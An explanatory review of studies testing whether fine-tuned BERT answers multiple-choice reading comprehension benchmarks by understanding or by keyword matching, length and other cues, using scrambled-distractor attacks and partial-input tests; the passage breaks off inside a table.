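# Does fine-tuned BERT learn keyword statistics or understanding from multiple-choice reading comprehension benchmarks?

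## What does multiple-choice reading comprehension ask, and how does BERT answer?

Multiple-choice reading comprehension is a test in which the reader gets a passage, a question and several options, and must pick the correct option. Schools set it for pupils. Computer scientists set it for language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, because marking takes no judgement and the result is a single number. Here is a short item from a Chinese high-school English exam. The passage describes Mike, a factory worker who is "often very tired after a day's work", and his wife Jenny, who "has no job, so she stays at home to cook the meals". The pupil has to complete the sentence "Jenny stays at home because":

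- A. she likes cooking
- B. she loves her husband very much
- C. she doesn't have a job
- D. she doesn't want to work

C is correct. A, B and D are distractors, which is what test writers call wrong options.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, used this item to study BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. After training on thousands of such questions, BERT answered far more of them correctly than guessing would. Si and colleagues concluded that it "mainly learns how keywords lead to correct prediction" and does not learn to understand or reason. For Jenny that would mean, roughly, that BERT chooses C because "job" appears close to "Jenny" and "home", and might choose it even if the sentence said something different about the job. Much stronger models have long since replaced BERT, but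 the claim matters for any reading test that researchers offer as evidence of understanding, because a high score is poor evidence if keywords are enough to pass.

### From text to a probability

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes training the model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses about 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, with no questions attached. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks 15% of them at random. It hides most of these behind a mask symbol, and BERT has to predict the originals from the words on both sides. BERT also gets pairs of text segments and has to predict whether the second followed the first in the source, which it does half the time. Knowing which words tend to appear together helps a lot in both tasks, though predicting some hidden words also requires grammar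 or facts.

The second stage is fine-tuning, which trains the pretrained model further on examples of one task. It adjusts all of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. Si and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, the larger version of BERT, which has 340 million parameters in 24 layers.

To answer the Jenny item, the program builds four sequences, one per option. Each starts with a classification marker, followed by the passage, the question and that option. A tag on each token shows whether it belongs to the passage. BERT turns each token into a vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers, and each layer updates every vector with information from all the others. The marker's vector in the last layer, written *h*ₖ for option *k*, can therefore reflect the whole sequence.

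Devlin and colleagues added only one new component for multiple-choice tasks, a vector *v* of the same length, which fine-tuning learns from scratch. The score of an option is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them number by number and add up the results):

$$s_k = v \cdot h_k$$

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

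Suppose the four endings get scores of 1.0, 0.2, 3.1 and 1.9. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 8%, 4%, 68% and 20%, so BERT answers C. During fine-tuning, the penalty for an item depends only on the probability given to the correct option. It is the negative logarithm of that probability, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A text feature that raises the correct option's probability therefore lowers the penalty just as much whether or not it has anything to do with what the passage says.

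BERT scores each option without the other three in its input, and only the softmax compares the four scores. Ran, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Option Comparison Network for Multiple-choice Reading Comprehension*, pointed out that people often compare the options before they read closely, and that most models of the time could not. They added a component that compares the options word by word, and BERT-large's accuracy on RACE, the collection that the Jenny item comes from, rose from 71.0% to 71.7%, so scoring the options separately lowers BERT's accuracy only slightly. A pupil might notice that C and D are both about work and drop the other two, but BERT cannot use this kind of cue, because a cue has to lie within one option, or between that option and the passage or question.

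### The test sets and BERT's scores

Si and colleagues used five datasets, two of which come in two parts. The table gives their sizes, the chance level (the accuracy of random guessing) and the accuracy of BERT-large on unaltered questions.

| Dataset | Texts | Questions: training / all | Options | Chance level | BERT-large, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest, MC160 | Crowdworkers' stories for young children | 280 / 640 | 4 | 25% | 74.7% |
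| MCTest, MC500 | Crowdworkers' stories for young children | 1,200 / 2,000 | 4 | 25% | 69.3% |
| RACE-M | English exams, pupils aged 12–15 | 25,421 / 28,293 | 4 | 25% | 75.6% |
| RACE-H | English exams, pupils aged 15–18 | 62,445 / 69,394 | 4 | 25% | 64.7% |
| MCScript | Crowdworkers' stories about everyday activities | 9,731 / 13,939 | 2 | 50% | 87.7% |
| MCScript2.0 | Crowdworkers' stories about everyday activities | 14,191 / 19,821 | 2 | 50% | 83.9% |
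| DREAM | Dialogues from English exams, learners aged 12–22 | 6,116 / 10,197 | 3 | 33.3% | 62.8% |

The scores in the last column are hard to compare directly because guessing would score about 50% on MCScript2.0 but only 25% on RACE-M. BERT's 83.9% on the first and 75.6% on the second both lie about two thirds of the way from chance to a perfect score. The MCScript2.0 figure also comes from the development set (questions normally kept for tuning a model), because the test set was not yet public, and Si and colleagues trained BERT on both MCScript collections together to get it. Scores also depend on training settings. Ran and colleagues got 68.8% with BERT-large on RACE-H, four points more than Si and colleagues did.

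The people who built these datasets knew that a program might succeed by keyword matching. It would choose an option because the option's words also occur in the passage or question, or tend to occur with words there, regardless of what the sentences mean. Each team tried to prevent this, and most measured the accuracy of a simple keyword matcher.

For *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid online crowdworkers to write short fictional stories with four questions each. The stories used a seven-year-old's vocabulary, and because they were invented, readers usually couldn't find the answers anywhere else. Writers had to use words from the story in the wrong answers and make at least two of the four questions depend on more than one sentence. For MC500, an automatic check also required at least two wrong answers to appear in the story if the correct one did.

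Teachers wrote the questions in *RACE*, which Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) collected from Chinese websites that publish school exams. Crowdworkers classified only 15.8% of a 500-question sample as plain word matching and 59.2% as needing some reasoning, within one sentence or across several. Lai and colleagues also tested a simple rule that slides a window along the passage and picks the option whose words, together with those of the question, best match the window. The rule scored 30.4% on RACE-H and 37.3% on RACE-M, compared with 51.5% on MCTest.

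*DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) has a similar origin. It takes dialogues from English exams and keeps three options per question. About 84% of the correct answers do not occur word for word in the dialogue. Picking the option that shares the most words with the dialogue gave 42.0% accuracy. Matching is often misleading because in 54.5% of the development questions, at least one distractor resembles the dialogue more closely than the correct option does.

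The two MCScript collections are meant to test script knowledge, which is what everyone knows about how everyday activities such as taking a shower or planting a tree usually go. For *MCScript* (Ostermann, Modi and colleagues, 2018), question writers saw the name of an activity but no story. From several correct answers, the team kept the one that shared the fewest words with the story, so a word-overlap rule reached only 54.4%. But a simple statistical classifier that used only text lengths, word overlap and the presence of particular words scored 79% on this collection when Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal (2019) rebuilt it in *MCScript2.0*. They blamed questions with a standard answer, such as where somebody washed their hair. For the new collection, they had writers ask about particular sentences in a story, then hid those sentences. They also used the same classifier to select, from several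 wrong answers, the one hardest to tell from the right one. The classifier scored 61% on the new collection.

On MCScript, BERT is only nine points ahead of a baseline classifier that cannot understand sentences, so a large part of its 87.7% could come from surface features. On RACE-H, it is 34 points ahead of the sliding-window baseline. If BERT relies on keywords there, it must use subtler links between words than literal repetition.

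Some of those links surely predate fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues tested this on DREAM with a model built on GPT, a pretrained language model from OpenAI that they fine-tuned in much the same way. It got 57.6% of the development questions right, but only 36.2%, barely above chance, when they started it from random parameters instead of pretrained ones. Such a model learns very little from about six thousand exam questions alone. Fine-tuning seems mostly to determine which parts of the pretrained knowledge the model uses.

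People do better than BERT on all the datasets for which the builders published a human score, but not always by much. Human accuracy was 98.2% on MCScript, 97.4% on MCScript2.0 and 95.5% on DREAM. Crowdworkers scored 85.1% on RACE-M and 69.4% on RACE-H, though Lai and colleagues suspected that some had not read the long passages carefully. Their 94.5% ceiling for RACE as a whole is the share of questions they judged valid rather than a measured human score.

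### Five ways to get Jenny right

BERT could choose C using the options alone. A statistical cue is a feature of the text, such as length or the word "not", that predicts the correct option in a dataset without being a reason for it. If options containing "doesn't" were correct more often than others in the training questions, fine-tuning would raise the scores of C and D, and BERT would have an even chance between them without using the passage. Professional test writers try to prevent this. In *EMBRACE*, a study of RACE's quality, Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) cite the advice that all options should have the same grammatical structure and about the same length. The Jenny item follows this advice fairly well, since its four options are all short clauses beginning with "she".

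Word overlap with the passage gets closer, but the result depends on how the words are counted. C shares three words with the three sentences about Mike and Jenny ("she", "a" and "job"). So does D ("she", "to" and "work"), while B shares two and A one. Counting shared words therefore leaves C and D tied. A slightly better rule is to count only the words shared with the sentence most like the question, which is the one about Jenny, and to ignore small words like "to". That sentence contains "job" but not "work", so this rule favors C. But if word endings are removed, "cooking" in A matches "cook", and A and C tie.

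A model can also use loose associations between words. Phrases like "stays at home" and "wife" may often appear near "job" in English text, and a model pretrained on billions of words can learn this whether or not those phrases appear in the passage. Sun and colleagues measured such associations crudely for DREAM by counting how often an option's words occur near the dialogue's words in a collection of Reddit posts, relative to how common the words are in general. Removing this feature from their classifier lowered its accuracy from 53.3% to 51.4%, so the associations helped, but not by much. Pretraining gives BERT much richer information of the same kind.

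World knowledge also favours C. Adults who spend the working day at home often have no job, so someone who hadn't read the passage might well guess C. In RACE this is a shortcut, a way of getting the right answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure. According to Zyrianova and colleagues, one basic requirement of a reading question is that nobody should be able to answer it without the text. But what counts as a shortcut depends on the test. In one MCScript item, somebody buys an oak and plants it in the garden, and the question is whether they dug the hole with a shovel or with their bare hands. The answer is not in the story. The item is meant to test knowledge of how people plant trees, although a model that has only learned to associate "dig" with "shovel" would also get it right.

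Finally, a reader can work out what the passage says. The passage uses "so" to present the missing job as the reason for staying at home. The question uses "because", so the reader has to reverse the order of cause and effect. The reader also has to recognize that "has no job" and "doesn't have a job" mean the same. The passage says that Jenny cooks, but not whether she likes it or wants to work. Answering this way takes some understanding, but the reader still stays close to the passage's wording. On the scale that Zyrianova and colleagues use for the distance between text and answer, C would probably count as a synonymous match, one step above literal repetition.

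A model can arrive at C by any of these routes, and its accuracy depends only on the answer it chooses. Averaging over thousands of questions doesn't show which route it took either. BERT scored about 65% on RACE-H. A model could get that score by working out the answers to 53% of the questions and guessing on the rest, or by using cues to answer that 53% without working out any of them. Real models probably mix the routes, perhaps within a single question.

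### Two kinds of test that can separate them

To tell the routes apart, researchers need cases where the routes lead to different options or where some of them are unavailable. One kind of test changes the input but not the fine-tuned model. For instance, Si and colleagues added the words of the sentence about tired Mike to each of the three distractors in the Jenny item and scrambled the result. The distractors became gibberish that shares more words with the passage than before. A person still picks C easily, but a keyword matcher may well switch to a distractor. If accuracy falls, as it mostly did when Si and colleagues tried such changes, the model's choices depended on something the change disturbed.

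The other kind of test changes the training. The experimenter shuffles or removes the words of the passages or questions, so that nobody could learn to read from what remains, and then fine-tunes a fresh BERT on the result. When part of the input is removed, this is called a partial-input test. A score well above chance, which Si and colleagues also found, shows that the dataset contains cues that remain after the shuffling or removal. It is weaker evidence about a BERT trained on intact passages, which is a different model and may have relied less on those cues because it could also use the passage.

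## Can scrambled keywords fool a fine-tuned BERT?

Researchers were already misleading reading models with added text before BERT existed. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A model answers each question by marking a span (a run of consecutive words) in the paragraph, rather than by choosing from a list of options. One paragraph says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. BiDAF, a reading model of the time, answered correctly. Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph. Although the new sentence is irrelevant to the question, BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

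In their procedure for writing such sentences, AddSent, a program first changes the meaning of the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. A question about the ABC division that handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution. The program then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park", and combines it with the changed question to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove sentences that contradict the real answer. Up to five versions remain, and AddSent uses the one on which the model does worst.

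Jia and Liang measured performance by F1 score, which gives partial credit when the chosen span overlaps with the correct one. Across sixteen published models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because people make occasional mistakes and AddSent keeps the lowest score from several tries. With a single randomly chosen sentence, people lost only 3.4 points, whereas BiDAF fell from 75.5 to 45.7. In the four models that Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the new errors were spans from the added sentence, so the models were being misled by that sentence rather than failing at random.

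Gibberish also worked. In a second procedure, a program started with ten random words and repeatedly swapped in common words or words from the question, guided by how much each swap hurt the model. Average F1 on four models fell to 6.7. But this search exploits the quirks of one model, and the same strings usually left the other models with scores between 45 and 61.

### How Si and colleagues built their attacks

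Si and colleagues applied the idea to BERT and multiple-choice tests, using gibberish that can be generated without a search. They changed only the test items and did not alter the fine-tuned model or the correct options.

One attack uses a program to join the question and all the distractors, shuffle the words and add the result to the end of the passage. In an MCScript story, the narrator wakes up and sees that it is "only 7:00". The question is "What time they wake up in the morning?" and the options are "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock". The added line is "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?" This line is meaningless, but it puts every word of the wrong option in the passage.

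The shuffling has to be thorough, because an added line that still said they woke at nine would make the distractor true. The program therefore shuffles again whenever a whole distractor survives intact, or when the following ratio is below a threshold:

$$\text{ShuffleDegree} = \frac{\text{minimum edit distance}}{\text{sequence length}}$$

The minimum edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. If punctuation marks and the parts of "9:00" count separately, the example has 13 tokens:

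| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What | time | they | wake | up | in | the | morning | ? | 9 | : | 00 | am |
| Scrambled | time | in | they | 00 | the | wake | What | am | morning | up | : | 9 | ? |

Only "they" and the colon keep their places. The scramble therefore takes at least eleven edits, one substitution for each of the other tokens, which gives a ShuffleDegree of 11/13, or 0.85. The average ShuffleDegree was above 0.65 for every attack on every dataset. Because the ratio only measures how much the word order changes, a line can score high and keep its meaning. Moving "9:00 am" from the end of this line to the front would give 8/13, or 0.62, and the line would still be readable.

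The other attacks change the distractors using either a random sentence from the passage or the correct answer. The program appends this text to each distractor in readable form, appends it and scrambles the combined text, or scrambles the text alone and replaces the distractor with it. In the Jenny item, replacing distractor A with the scrambled sentence about Mike gives "'s work . is very He after a tired often day".

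People would probably still find the correct option easily, but Si and colleagues, unlike Jia and Liang, give no human scores to confirm it.

### What happened to the scores

The table shows BERT's accuracy on four of the seven test sets. The last column is the average change across all seven, as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Change to the test items | MC500 | RACE-H | MCScript | DREAM | Average relative change |
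|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 64.7 | 87.7 | 62.8 | |
| Question and distractors, scrambled, added to the passage | 31.6 | 34.5 | 36.2 | 42.0 | −49.5% |
| Passage sentence appended to each distractor | 19.1 | 49.6 | 38.6 | 35.2 | −50.3% |
| Same, then scrambled | 43.4 | 50.3 | 29.9 | 59.3 | −37.3% |
| Scrambled passage sentence replaces each distractor | 36.7 | 43.3 | 14.5 | 30.6 | −54.7% |
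| Correct answer appended to each distractor | 38.5 | 43.6 | 79.2 | 47.9 | −26.3% |
| Same, then scrambled | 66.2 | 50.0 | 75.4 | 76.1 | −8.2% |
| Scrambled correct answer replaces each distractor | 63.6 | 44.1 | 55.6 | 41.2 | −27.4% |
| *Chance level* | *25* | *25* | *50* | *33.3* | |

The relative changes are hard to interpret because a model that guesses still gets some questions right. Falling to chance accuracy would mean losing 61% of BERT's accuracy on RACE-H but only 43% on MCScript. With the scrambled line added to the passage, BERT lost 58.7% of its accuracy on MCScript, which put it well below chance, and 46.7% on RACE-H, where it stayed above chance.

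The most striking result is BERT's 14.5% accuracy on MCScript, where it chose the gibberish in 85.5% of the items. If the scrambled sentences had merely made BERT choose at random, its accuracy on the 2,797 two-option test questions would almost certainly have been between 47% and 53%. Reversing all of its choices would have given a score nearly as high as BERT's on the unaltered test. Any kind of disturbance can lower accuracy, but a score this far below chance means that something about the gibberish consistently leads BERT to choose it. Keyword matching predicts this, because every word of the scrambled sentence also occurs in the passage.

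MCScript makes the comparison unusually uneven, however, because a sentence copied from the story matches it completely, while the correct answers are short and share few words with the story by design. According to Ostermann and colleagues, answers average 3.6 words, and 29% of the questions are yes/no questions, many of which offer only "yes" and "no" as options. The answer "yes" has no words in common with a story about a shower.

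On RACE-H, the same attack cut BERT's accuracy by a third, to 43.3%. Random scoring would have given 25%, because the correct option had to beat three scrambled sentences, so BERT did not generally prefer the gibberish. One likely reason is that word overlap is a poor guide to the answers on RACE, as the sliding-window rule's low score showed, so fine-tuning on RACE rewards relying on it less.

On MCTest, BERT fell below chance under a different attack, which added a readable passage sentence to the end of each distractor. It scored 17.5% on MC160 and 19.1% on MC500. Si and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets, from which BERT may have learned little beyond exact matching. Scrambling the words in the added sentences raised its accuracy to 46.5% and 43.4%, so BERT was evidently responding to runs of words in their original order, not just to the presence of the words.

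### Evidence that BERT noticed word order

The DREAM results are harder to explain by keywords alone. In one DREAM item, the correct option is "Continue her dancing class" and one distractor is "Consult her dancing teacher". The attack that appends the correct answer and scrambles everything turns this distractor into something like "class her teacher continue consult dancing her dancing". Every distractor now contains all the words of the correct answer, so a model that only matched keywords would find them in every option. Yet BERT's accuracy rose from 62.8% to 76.1%.

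When the distractors held the same words in readable order, accuracy was 47.9%. The 28-point gap can only come from word order. This result contradicts Si and colleagues, who conclude from their attacks that BERT "is not able to detect the correct word order or the grammar". On DREAM, BERT seems to have given many of the garbled options low scores, and garbling made them easier to reject than the exam writers' distractors.

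Words from the original distractors also helped. When Si and colleagues dropped these words and used only the scrambled correct answer, accuracy on DREAM was just 41.2%. They noticed a similar effect with passage sentences, where BERT did better when the mixture still included the original distractor. So BERT had learned which words count against an option as well as which count for it. This is still a kind of keyword use, though subtler than matching.

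Replacing each distractor with a scrambled copy of the correct answer is the cleanest test of word order in the set, because all the options then have the same words and the same length. A model that ignored word order would score at chance. BERT scored 68.8% on MC160, 63.6% on MC500, 49.1% on RACE-M and 44.1% on RACE-H, far above the 25% expected from guessing, though a person would presumably get nearly all of them right. On MCScript it scored 55.6%, where chance is 50%. That low score is partly unavoidable, because scrambling a one-word answer such as "yes" leaves two identical options.

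### One item, word by word

To see what changes BERT's choice, Si and colleagues took an item from MCScript2.0 in which the narrator orders pizzas by phone. The question is "When did they bring total $38.25?", the marked answer is "when pizza delivered", and the distractor is "at the counter". They mixed the distractor with the passage sentence "Then, I found a number to call", scrambled the result, and added it one token at a time to a distractor that started empty.

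Because BERT scores each option separately, any change in the probabilities must come from the distractor's score. With two options, the softmax gives the difference between the scores as

$$s_{\text{distractor}} - s_{\text{answer}} = \ln \frac{P(\text{distractor})}{P(\text{answer})}$$

and the effect of each added token follows from the probabilities that Si and colleagues report.

| Distractor so far | Probability of correct option | Change in distractor's score |
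|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.893 | |
| + the | 0.880 | +0.13 |
| + full stop | 0.822 | +0.46 |
| + comma | 0.808 | +0.09 |
| + Then | 0.782 | +0.16 |
| + I | 0.798 | −0.10 |
| + a | 0.794 | +0.02 |
| + number | 0.458 | +1.52 |
| + counter | 0.583 | −0.50 |
| + at | 0.496 | +0.35 |
| + found | 0.265 | +1.00 |
| + to | 0.216 | +0.27 |
| + call | 0.099 | +0.92 |

The word "number" has the largest effect and switches the prediction to the distractor. Si and colleagues attribute this to a match with 38.25 in the question. That match would not be literal, so BERT would have to associate the word "number" with a numeral, which it could have learned in pretraining. Literal matching with the passage is also possible, since "number", "found" and "call" all come from the passage sentence and together account for about four fifths of the total rise. "Counter", from the original distractor, has the opposite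 effect. A full stop adds nearly half as much as "found", which is hard to describe as a keyword effect.

This single example shows how a few content words can overturn a prediction, but not how often they do. The effect of each token also depends on the tokens already present. The item itself is odd: the narrator asks for "carry out", which normally means collecting the pizzas oneself, so "at the counter" may be the better answer.

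### Unfamiliar input

The fine-tuning data contained no scrambled options, so BERT was never trained to give nonsense a low score. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore reflect a lack of training on such options, which do not appear in exams.

Other work supports this objection. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that was pretrained for longer, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. When they shuffled the words of the second sentence, RoBERTa still gave the same answer in 79.4% of cases. Its average confidence on altered sentence pairs was about 95%, although crowdworkers classified 94% of the shuffled sentences as incomprehensible. Ordinary fine-tuning had not required models to recognize meaningless input, but when Gupta and colleagues explicitly trained them to do so, they learned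 to reject it without losing accuracy on normal sentences.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to distinguish gaps in the training data from weaknesses in the model. They trained a model further on a small number of altered examples, then tested it on both altered and unaltered ones. If both scores are high, the original training data lacked variety. If the model doesn't improve, the weakness probably lies in the model. One test set contained sentences with the pointless phrase "and true is true" added, and training on 100 such examples closed over 90% of one model's performance gap. On Jia and Liang's altered SQuAD paragraphs, 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap for BiDAF, but its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by about 7%.

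Even if training on scrambled distractors fully restored BERT's accuracy, BERT might not be any better at reading. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with added sentences, and its F1 score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. BERT could likewise learn to reject anything ungrammatical. Si and colleagues did not train BERT on scrambled distractors, so we can't tell from their attacks how much of the lost accuracy this training would restore.

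The unfamiliarity of scrambled text explains some of the results better than others. If strange input only made BERT's scores erratic, accuracy should fall only to about chance. It can fall far below chance only if BERT gives the strange options high scores, which might happen for reasons unrelated to keyword matching. The attack on the passage mostly avoids this problem because all the options remain normal sentences or phrases, and BERT reads the same scrambled line with each of them. The line can favor the distractor only through some connection with the distractor's words. BERT still scored 36.2% on MCScript and 41.2% on MCScript2.0, both clearly below the 50% expected by chance. These scores are less extreme than the 14.5%, but they are better evidence of keyword matching.

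### Length and other reasons to prefer an option

A passage sentence is usually much longer than the distractor it replaces or joins, so BERT may have preferred some of the altered distractors for their length. Si and colleagues rejected this explanation, writing that length and performance "are not correlated, with relatively large negative correlation coefficient scores". They plotted the change in accuracy against the change in the distractors' length for the attack that appends a passage sentence and scrambles the result. The correlation was −0.64 on MCScript, −0.40 on RACE-M, and −0.43 across all attacks and datasets.

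That is a misreading. A negative correlation means that accuracy fell more where the distractors had grown more, as one would expect if BERT favored long options, while a correlation of zero would mean no linear relation. In the same analysis, Si and colleagues describe a correlation of −0.34 between ShuffleDegree and accuracy on RACE-M as a weak tendency. They also found a correlation of 0.77 on MCScript between the length of the correct answer and the change in accuracy, meaning that BERT lost less accuracy under the attack when the correct answer was longer. On RACE-M that correlation was −0.40, so the pattern is not consistent.

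Fine-tuning could have taught BERT a preference for length. A rule that always picks the longest option scores 35.0% on MC500, where chance is 25%, and 58.7% on MCScript2.0, where chance is 50%. The advantage is smaller on RACE-H (29.2%) and almost absent on DREAM (34.3%, with chance at 33.3%). Its near absence on DREAM might help explain why BERT did so well there with distractors about twice their normal length. But length is a poor explanation for the MC500 result, where accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 66.2% even though appending the scrambled correct answer also made the distractors much longer.

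The correlations alone can't separate the effect of length from that of matching words, because a longer passage sentence also contains more matching words. Neither explains every result. Length plays no part when the scrambled correct answer replaces the distractors, yet BERT's accuracy on RACE-M still fell from 75.6% to 49.1%. Length also plays no part in the attack on the passage, which leaves the options unchanged. It may plausibly have contributed to the results of the attacks that put a passage sentence into the distractors, including the 14.5% result.

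Later experiments with better controls show that option length alone can shift a model's choices. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o lengthen one wrong option, without adding hints, in questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge with no passages. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small language model, fell from 60.3% to 36.3%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 85.2% to 83.3%. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) asked models that process images to pick the right description of a photograph. With bird photos and no species names, GPT-4o scored 71.2% when all the descriptions were long and 45.2% when only the correct one was short. Shorter descriptions also contain less information, but that explains only part of the loss, because GPT-4o scored 62.8% when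 all four were short. These results make a length effect in BERT more plausible, but none of these models is a fine-tuned BERT.

Fine-tuned BERT also prefers some answer options regardless of their length or the passage. Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, collected 8,372 options from RACE and tested each one on questions it did not belong to. BERT repeatedly chose some of them, which they call magnet options. Replacing one distractor with "A, B and C" cut BERT-large's accuracy on RACE from 68.1% to 16.7%. Using "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" instead cut it to 52.4%, although most RACE passages have nothing to do with a movie. Twenty people who answered 20 questions online did as well with magnet options (94% correct) as without them (90%).

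The movie sentence is fluent English, so neither scrambling nor keywords from the passage can explain why BERT chose it. BERT had probably learned that options of this type tend to be correct in RACE. A high score for a strange distractor in Si and colleagues' experiments therefore doesn't by itself show that BERT matched it with the passage. A scrambled sentence of the same length from a different passage would have been a useful control, but they did not test one. If BERT had chosen it much less often than one from the passage at hand, the difference would have measured the matching directly.

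Lin and colleagues also found that training can remove much of the effect. They fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on questions that each had an extra irrelevant option, drawn from 400 strong magnets. Its accuracy with "A, B and C" among the options rose from 9.4% to 57.6%, while its accuracy on normal questions fell only slightly, from 61.4% to 60.1%. The pull of magnets not used in this training weakened too, so the model had learned more than a list of options to avoid.

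### Scrambled sentences in Arabic

*What does BERT learn from Arabic machine reading comprehension datasets?* (Albilali, Al-Twairesh and Hosny, 2021) adapted the attack on the passage for AraBERT, a BERT model pretrained on Arabic text. Its four datasets require span extraction, as SQuAD does, so there are no options to match with the passage and no chance level of 25% or 50% to compare the scores with. Unlike in multiple choice, the model can also pick its answer from the scrambled text.

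Albilali and colleagues scrambled a random sentence from the passage together with the words of either the question or the answer, or scrambled the question together with the answer. Mixing question words with a random sentence lowered scores the most on average. On the Arabic part of the TyDi QA dataset, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 68.9% to 48.5%, and the average relative loss over all four datasets was 34.5%. With answer words instead of question words, the average loss was only 14.9%. AraBERT apparently tends to pick answers near words from the question, much as BiDAF did in the Jeff Dean example. The losses were smallest on a dataset with very short questions, which add fewer question words to the scrambled sentence.

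One score, AraBERT's F1 on MLQA (a set of questions translated from English), rose from 39.6 to 43.7 when the question was mixed with the answer, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 23.7% to 19.5%. The scrambled text contained the answer's words, usually out of order or separated by other words, so a model that picked its span from there could earn partial credit without finding the answer in the real passage.

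## How well does BERT score when the passage or question is removed?

Partial-input tests measure how many items a model still gets right when the passage, the question or both are missing. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the usual procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The experimenter removes the same parts from every training and test item, then trains and tests a new model on what is left.

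Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied such tests to five reading comprehension datasets, after other researchers had used them on questions about pictures and on pairs of sentences. In one of the datasets, the Children's Book Test, each passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, and the question is the next sentence with one word missing, which the model picks from ten candidates. When the missing word was a name, a reading model of the time chose correctly in 74.9% of the items. Without a usable passage it still scored 50.6%, where guessing would give 10%. When the missing word was a verb, a simpler model did slightly better without the passage (55.7%) than with it (52.5%), presumably because the rest of the sentence narrows down the verb.

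SQuAD looked much better, with the F1 score falling from 79.1 to 4.0 without a usable passage. Kaushik and Lipton praised the dataset as unusually carefully designed, but they also pointed out that much of the drop comes from the answer format. A model that answers by marking a span needs text to mark, so they gave it random words with the answers to several questions scattered among them. Guessing is far easier on a multiple-choice question, where the correct answer is always one of a few options. Kaushik and Lipton did not test any of the datasets that Si and colleagues used.

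### BERT's scores on reduced items

Si and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh BERT-large on each reduced version of their datasets. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, along with the score of a rule that always picks the longest option.

| Dataset | Chance level | Longest option | Options only | No passage | No question | Complete items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 | 25.0 | 34.6 | 31.8 | 38.7 | 61.7 | 74.7 |
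| MC500 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 59.5 | 69.3 |
| RACE-M | 25.0 | 29.1 | 41.9 | 48.1 | 57.7 | 75.6 |
| RACE-H | 25.0 | 29.2 | 45.3 | 51.5 | 57.8 | 64.7 |
| MCScript | 50.0 | 55.0 | 72.5 | 76.8 | 84.5 | 87.7 |
| MCScript2.0 | 50.0 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 73.6 | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| DREAM | 33.3 | 34.3 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 62.2 | 62.8 |

On RACE-H, BERT got more than half of the questions right after training without passages. The longest-option rule scored only 29.2% there, so BERT must have learned something other than a preference for long options. On MC160, however, BERT with only the options scored 31.8%, below the rule's 34.6%, so Si and colleagues aren't quite right that BERT did much better than this rule in all their reduced settings. MC160 has just 280 training questions, apparently too few for BERT to learn even to prefer long options.

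When given complete items from RACE, BERT scored 10.9 points higher on the middle-school questions than on the high-school ones. When the passages were removed, it scored 3.4 points lower on the middle-school questions than on the high-school ones.

Without the passage, BERT got most of its above-chance accuracy from the answer options rather than the question. Adding the question to the options raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on DREAM and by 6.2 points on RACE-H, compared with the 20.3 points above chance that BERT got from the options alone. Such scores could come from flaws in the options or from world knowledge, and the totals do not distinguish between them.

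### The above-chance share

The above-chance share puts scores from datasets with different chance levels on the same scale. It is the fraction of a model's gain over chance that remains when part of the input is missing:

$$\text{above-chance share} = \frac{\text{reduced score} - \text{chance}}{\text{full score} - \text{chance}}$$

On RACE-H, BERT scored 39.7 points above chance with complete items and 26.5 without passages, so it kept about 67% (26.5/39.7) of its margin over chance. A share of 0% would mean that BERT does no better than guessing when part of the item is removed, and 100% that the removal doesn't change its score.

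| Dataset | Share, no passage | Share, options only | Share, no question | Points lost without passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 | 28% | 14% | 74% | 36.0 |
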